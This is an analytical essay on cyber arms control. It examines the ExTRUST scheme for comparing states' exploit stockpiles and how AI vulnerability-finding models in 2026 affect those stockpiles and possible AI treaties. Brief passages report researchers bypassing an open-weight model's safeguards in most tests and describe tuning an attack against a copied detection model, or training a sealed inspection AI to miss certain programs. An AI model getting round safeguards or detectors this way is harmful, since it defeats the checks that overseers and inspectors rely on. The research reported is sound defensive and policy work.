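Connection records help only after an attack. They do not address exploit stockpiles, which are the vulnerabilities and exploits that states keep secret for later use. This secrecy leaves the states' own computers open to attack too. In 2017 attackers used EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

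In *EXTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) propose a way to shrink these stockpiles. They assume that rival states hold some of the same exploits. A shared exploit is less useful as a weapon, because the rival may have protected itself, and more dangerous to leave unpatched, because the rival may use it. States should therefore be more willing to report it to the manufacturer. The difficulty is finding the shared exploits when no state will show its list. Reinhold worked out what arms control requires of a system that does this, Philipp Kuehn designed the identifier and a first prototype, and the cryptographers Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider developed the final version. Reuter helped refine the paper.

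The overlap between states' stockpiles is not publicly known. In their verification chapter, Reinhold and Reuter cite the nearest figures, from a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study estimated that a zero-day lasts 6.9 years on average, and that after a year others have found and publicly disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile, or about 29 exploits out of 500. This figure does not measure the overlap between states, because a rival agency that finds the same flaw will not publish it. The overlap could be far higher or far lower than 5.7 per cent, depending on whether the agencies study the same popular products or have different targets. ExTRUST would not affect the exploits that only one state knows, which are the most valuable ones.

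### Describing a flaw in a standard way

A comparison works only if two states describe the same flaw in exactly the same way. Kuehn's identifier is based on the format of the US government's public vulnerability database, without the free text. It keeps the affected platform and the class of weakness, and adds the name of the function, or block of code, that contains the flaw. A made-up identifier might combine a certain router model, "out-of-bounds write" and "parse_login_request".

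Reinhold and colleagues estimate that there are about 2^19 platforms, 2^9 weakness classes and 2^53 possible function names, if a name consists of up to three English words. Multiplying these numbers gives 2^81 possible identifiers, or about 2.4 × 10^24.

In the prototype, each state put its identifiers through a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length that nobody can turn back into the text. Each state then entered its codes in a blockchain, a shared ledger with a full copy held by every participant. Two identical codes meant a shared flaw, and any state could search for matches on its own at any time.

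A state could also put guesses through the same hash function and look for the results in its copy of the ledger. It would do this on its own computers, so nobody else would notice. Trying all 2^81 identifiers at a billion guesses a second would take about 77 million years, but an attacker could narrow the search for open-source software, where anyone can read the function names. For one version of a program with 50,000 functions, the 512 weakness classes leave about 26 million candidates, which an ordinary computer can test in minutes. Reinhold and colleagues themselves call the number of identifiers very small in this context. In one place they give it as 28 bits, which matches their estimate without the function names (2^19 × 2^9 = 2^28).

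A slower hash function would only delay the guessing. A more detailed identifier would be harder to guess, but it would make two teams more likely to describe the same flaw differently. In the prototype, a state could also copy a rival's code from the ledger and enter it as its own, which would produce a false match.

### Comparing lists without showing them

The final version replaces the ledger with multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The parties break the calculation into simple logical steps and carry these out together on scrambled data. Each party learns no more than if everyone had given their lists to an honest referee. Reinhold and colleagues chose a protocol that protects an honest state even if all the others cheat together. They rejected the secure areas built into some commercial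 processors because states would have to trust the country that makes the chips.

For each flaw, a state enters the hashed identifier and two random numbers, called keys. One key means "only this state has it" and the other means "another state has it too". A state with few exploits adds random dummy entries to hide the size of its stock. The joint calculation sorts all the entries into one hidden list, so that identical identifiers are next to each other, and then compares neighbouring entries. It publishes the keys that apply, in random order.

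In this example A and B hold the same router flaw. Short numbers stand in for the real keys, which are 256 bits long.

| State | Entry | Key if unique | Key if shared | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Router flaw | 417 | 882 | 882 |
| A | Mail server flaw | 305 | 764 | 305 |
| B | Router flaw | 590 | 123 | 123 |
| B | Database flaw | 671 | 248 | 671 |
| C | Phone flaw | 936 | 459 | 936 |
| C | Dummy | 512 | 178 | 512 |

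All three states see the same six numbers. A recognises 882 and knows that another state has its router flaw, but not whether that state is B or C. B learns the same from 123. C finds only its two "unique" keys. It cannot interpret the other numbers, so it cannot tell whether anyone else had a match. The full design compares each entry with both of its neighbours, so it publishes two keys per entry, but the owner reads them in the same way.

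If only A and B take part, each learns from a match that the other holds the same flaw. Reinhold and colleagues describe a variant that reports a match only when a set number of states, three or more, hold the same flaw. In a larger group, the variant would hide the holders better but find fewer matches.

A state can no longer test guesses in private, but it can still enter them as if they were real exploits, because the cryptography does not check whether they are. This is much slower, since testing all 26 million candidates for that one program would take about 70 years at 1,000 new guesses per daily run. But a state that already has a good idea of what its rival knows could still confirm it this way.

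In exchange, the designers gave up their requirement that any state be able to check for matches alone and at any time. Multi-party computation needs the other states to take part, so a state can hold up a run by staying away. Reinhold and colleagues consider this a weak limitation because the need to cooperate also prevents states from guessing in secret. Reinhold nevertheless writes in the summary of his dissertation that each party can run ExTRUST independently, which is true only of the prototype.

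The calculation is slow, but fast enough for diplomacy. Reinhold and colleagues give these running times in minutes:

| Entries per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The times are estimates because Reinhold and colleagues ran random circuits, which are arbitrary sequences of logical steps, instead of the actual comparison. The circuits had the same number of the most computationally demanding operations. They used five servers with a simulated long-distance connection and do not explain how these represented ten or fifteen states. Still, even the longest time is only a little over eight hours, which is short enough for a weekly run. Larger groups could hand the calculation to a few servers, but they would then have to trust the operators not to conspire.

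### What states would do with a match

A match does not oblige either state to disclose the flaw. In a 2018 paper with Matthias Schulze, Reinhold described disclosure as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would be safer if all states reported their flaws, but a state that reports alone gives up an advantage that its rivals keep. ExTRUST improves this situation for shared flaws, because one state's report is enough. If A reports the router flaw, the manufacturer can repair it for everyone, and B's exploit loses its value too.

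A could instead quietly protect its own military networks and keep the exploit for use against countries that do not know about it. It could also use the exploit at once, before B reports the flaw. Reinhold and colleagues do not discuss this second possibility, in which the system would temporarily increase the danger it is meant to reduce. States could also leave their best exploits out of the comparison, but then they would not learn whether a rival has them.

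All of this assumes that the matches are correct. Two different flaws of the same class in the same function would get the same identifier, and a state might then give up an exploit that nobody else had. Reinhold and colleagues call false matches negligibly rare, but their argument covers only accidental collisions between hashes or keys. Elsewhere in the paper they accept that two different flaws can share an identifier.

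Reinhold and colleagues are less concerned about missed matches, which may be common. The catalogue of weaknesses has broad and narrow classes, so two analysts can classify the same flaw differently and both be right. Commercial software often ships without its function names, so analysts must invent their own. They leave open whether experts working separately would write identical identifiers. Researchers could test this without any government's cooperation by giving several teams the same set of published flaws and counting how often their identifiers agree.

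## What the cyber work implies for military AI

ExTRUST and the connection records would have to work among armed forces that leave more and more decisions to software. In *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Reinhold and Reuter (2022) asked early what this would mean for arms control. They call AI and cyber tools "natural siblings" because both consist of code and need similar skills. The revised version, *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024), keeps the argument almost unchanged.

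### Software that reacts faster than people

Reinhold and Reuter see several reasons why armed forces will combine AI with cyber weapons. Large malware platforms such as Flame consist of modules that developers can exchange, so an AI component is easy to add. Developers can also train the AI in a simulated network whose every detail they control, which keeps costs down.

The main pressure to automate comes from speed. As more devices go online, defenders have more data to search for signs of an attack and less time to respond. People are too slow, so software has to filter the information for them or act by itself. Reinhold and Reuter expect that defensive systems might eventually block attacks with no human involved. They cite MonsterMind, a programme backed by the US National Security Agency and exposed by Edward Snowden, as an early sign of automation in attack. They associate it with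 the automatic infection of possible targets. They also expect commercial security products to make officers more willing to accept such systems and more afraid of doing without them.

Many AI systems produce an answer without showing how they reached it. Researchers are working on ways to let an operator follow the reasoning as it happens or reconstruct it afterwards. Reinhold and Reuter regard both as largely theoretical, and doubt that anyone could follow the reasoning live when a response has to be almost instant. Operators might approve whatever the system suggests. In a crisis, a government might then be unable to explain to its rival why its systems had acted, and so lose a way of calming the situation.

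An automatic counterattack leaves little time for a phone call between rival governments, whether an opaque AI system or a simple rule triggers it, although a government could at least show its rival a simple rule afterwards. Limiting automatic counterattacks would reduce this danger more directly than better explanations of the AI's decisions would.

AI could also make attribution harder. Analysts who use it to interpret the traces of an attack may get a wrong answer because the developers trained it badly or because the attacker planted false clues. Reinhold and Reuter add that an attacker who obtains the model and its training data can rebuild it, then adjust an attack until the copy fails to detect it or attributes it to someone else. Connection records would be useful as a separate source of evidence, as long as investigators did not feed them into the same model and accept its conclusion.

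### Using AI to check an agreement

Reinhold and Reuter also see ways AI could help inspectors. It could look for anomalies in the information that states exchange, search satellite images for military sites, and track the spread of cyber weapons. People who copy malicious code usually modify it, so a search for an exact match fails, but a trained model can estimate how closely a new sample resembles a known one. The same technique can help identify attackers, because military units tend to reuse their tools and habits. Security companies already compare samples in this way. These comparisons may become less reliable as attackers let AI write their code, since groups that use the same model could end up with a similar style.

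Their most ambitious idea addresses the problem that inspecting a cyber weapon can destroy its value. A state would put its software into a sealed AI system, which would show the rival only whether the software is a weapon, without revealing the code. Arms control researchers have worked on similar devices that check nuclear warheads without showing the inspector the measurements. A digital fingerprint, like the one for the logging software, would reveal any tampering with the AI.

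The fingerprint would prove that the system had not changed since the parties sealed it, but not that it classified programs correctly. Whoever trained it could have trained it to miss certain programs, and the other side could not detect this by inspecting the model. Giving each state a copy to test would help, but it would also allow the attack that Reinhold and Reuter describe for attribution. A state could keep changing its weapon until its copy of the system stopped flagging it.

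Developers would also need many examples that the parties had already agreed to classify as weapons or non-weapons, and few exist. Several parameters in Reinhold and Reuter's assessment model, such as secure storage and strategic purpose, cannot be determined from code. They call these ideas "mere outlines" and leave the practical problems to later work.

### AI that finds vulnerabilities

The 2024 version still describes AI as "just beginning" to enter military cyber systems and does not discuss large language models. Reinhold and Reuter treat AI mainly as a way to sort data and make quick decisions. In the same chapter they warn about exploit stockpiles, but they do not consider that AI might find the vulnerabilities that exploits use.

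By 2026 it was doing so on a large scale. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can read a program, work out where it might fail, test its guesses and return a working exploit. Anthropic first gave it to a small group of large US firms for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the test doesn't show how the model would do against an alert opponent, but it does support the expectation that attacks would need less human direction.

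Similar abilities spread quickly. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model.

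Two other groups have measured the delay. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a delay of four to seven months for slightly older open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimates use different tests and models, but by either one, governments would have well under a year to agree on limits before a new ability became available to everyone.

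### Fuller or emptier stockpiles

ExTRUST is useful only if rival states hold some of the same exploits. AI could make this overlap more common, because people who run the same tools on the same code tend to find the same flaws. It could also leave states with fewer exploits to compare, if manufacturers find and repair the flaws first.

The best evidence of overlap comes from developers of the Linux operating system. In April, the maintainer greg k-h (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication", as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports. According to new project documentation, several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day. The documentation also requires people to report such bugs publicly because a private list offers little secrecy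 when so many people already know about them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

These rates look far higher than the 5.7 per cent a year in the 2017 RAND study, though the two are not directly comparable. The Linux reports concern public code, whereas an intelligence agency may be searching an industrial controller that few others examine. So the overlap has probably grown for flaws that common AI tools can find in widely used software, but perhaps not for other flaws.

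There is also evidence of large-scale repair. Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with technology firms in China and Russia, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, while fixing reported flaws as fast as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4 per cent. Most of the decline was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure.

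This does not show that the firms emptied anyone's stockpile, because the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. Suppose a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14. If the firms then disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share exploited falls from 1.4 to about 0.6 per cent. Mosk thinks the model found flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. If so, defenders mainly removed flaws that attackers might have found later. Flaws that a state holds but has never used would not appear in the attack data, and Mosk notes that disclosures do not reveal the total stock.

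The most valuable items in a stockpile may also be the hardest for AI to reproduce. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes a bug from an exploit chain, which combines several flaws and techniques to reliably give an attacker control of a well-protected device. In 2024 one broker offered five to seven million dollars for such access to an iPhone. A cheap list of suspected bugs can't replace a working chain. However, a chain can fail when the manufacturer fixes one of the flaws it uses, so a large wave of fixes could break chains that no AI has found as a whole. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026.

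In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin describes the limiting case, in which defenders find every flaw and attackers have no zero-days left. He also asks whether each new generation of models will keep finding flaws that the previous one missed. Stockpiles would then refill, and the side that got the new model first would have the advantage. Glasswing gave that advantage to American firms. According to SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?*, in July 2026 the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to find vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The defence department takes part, so a rival would have to trust that the American armed forces don't keep some of the flaws for themselves.

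Attackers can manage with fewer zero-days because a security fix reveals the flaw to anyone who studies it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Closed source code offers limited protection. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, which is closed source, the model produced eight complete exploits that took full control of the system. A state could therefore give up much of its stockpile and still attack computers in the days or weeks before their owners install an update.

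Agencies that expect to lose their exploits may also be tempted to use them while they still work. The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raises this possibility but gives reasons to doubt it. AI may not find the best exploits, and waiting for an important target may still be worth the risk.

This makes ExTRUST's assumption of overlap look stronger than it did in 2023, but a match may be less useful. If Linux developers repair a flaw within days, even a weekly comparison would often reveal the match too late to matter. The system would be more useful for products that take months to update, but the evidence of overlap is weakest for those products.

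### What an agreement could limit at each stage

States could instead try to limit the AI itself. Reinhold and Reuter expect this to meet most of the same difficulties as limiting malware. AI models are easy to copy, nobody can usefully count them, and often the only evidence that a model is civilian rather than military is what its owner says. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, likewise consider a ban on all military AI infeasible, though they think arms control may be possible in specific cases. Reinhold and Reuter mention trade in training data as one possible starting point. They leave the details to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter Reinhold wrote alone for the same 2022 volume. Training data belongs to only the first stage in the life of an AI system, and the possible limits and checks differ at each stage.

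**Training data.** States could require export licences for specialised military datasets, such as sensor recordings of tanks or collections of attack code, much as they do for other sensitive goods. Licensing fails once someone copies the data, and security companies need the same attack code to train their defences. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities, and the ability came from better reasoning about code in general. A ban on special training data would not have prevented it. Restricting data might do more to limit systems that depend on scarce military recordings.

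Training the largest models requires large data centres, which are hard to hide, so the outside measures in Reinhold and Reuter's verification chapter suit AI training better than they suit cyber operations. States could agree to declare every site above a certain power level, or to keep all sites below it.

A fixed limit would soon be out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That growth comes from both more chips and better ones, so it does not show how much more a site can do with the same electricity. They also report that performance in running finished models can improve much more than the raw speed of the chips suggests. A simple fix to the 10-kilowatt example might lower the limit in line with chip speed, but a treaty that did only this could still allow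 far more AI work than the parties intended.

The limit would also be hard to negotiate. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A common ceiling would restrict the United States first, and a freeze would preserve its lead. Power readings would also reveal as little about the purpose of a model as they do about the purpose of a server.

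States could restrict who may receive a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned. Anthropic did this as a private company when it limited access to Mythos Preview and excluded firms controlled from China and Russia. An inspector could examine how a company guards the weights. But GLM-5.3 shows that a rival can develop comparable abilities without stealing anything. Once its developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies, which is the closest parallel with malware.

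Running a model also takes far less electricity than training it. If an hour on one chip costs two dollars and the chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, the $1,000 for a Firefox exploit buys 500 hours, which use 500 kilowatt-hours. Spread over a week, that is about three kilowatts, less than a third of the ceiling in the 10-kilowatt example. The price and power draw are assumptions, but even a large error would not make such work visible from outside. A power limit could slow the development of new models but would do almost nothing to restrict the use of existing ones.

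A rule on deployment could state which decisions a military system may take without human approval. Inspectors could test an approved version and use the digital fingerprint that Reinhold and Reuter propose to confirm that the same version is still installed. They could not tell what was running on machines they had not seen, and a state could replace the software after the inspectors left. Human approval would also be a weak check if the operator had only a second to give it.

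Reinhold and Reuter expect cyber policymakers to learn from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people have discussed the human role for longer. The Science Diplomat reported that governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether these will be legally binding. If the rules required human control, negotiators would face the same choice as in cyberspace between checking the software and judging what a state does with it.

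An agreement could restrict use by forbidding certain acts, such as an AI-run attack on a hospital or a power grid, whatever the system's design. As with other rules on actions, the weak point is attribution, which AI makes harder. If anyone can download a capable model, far more groups could have carried out a given attack, and a government that did carry it out could more easily blame someone else.
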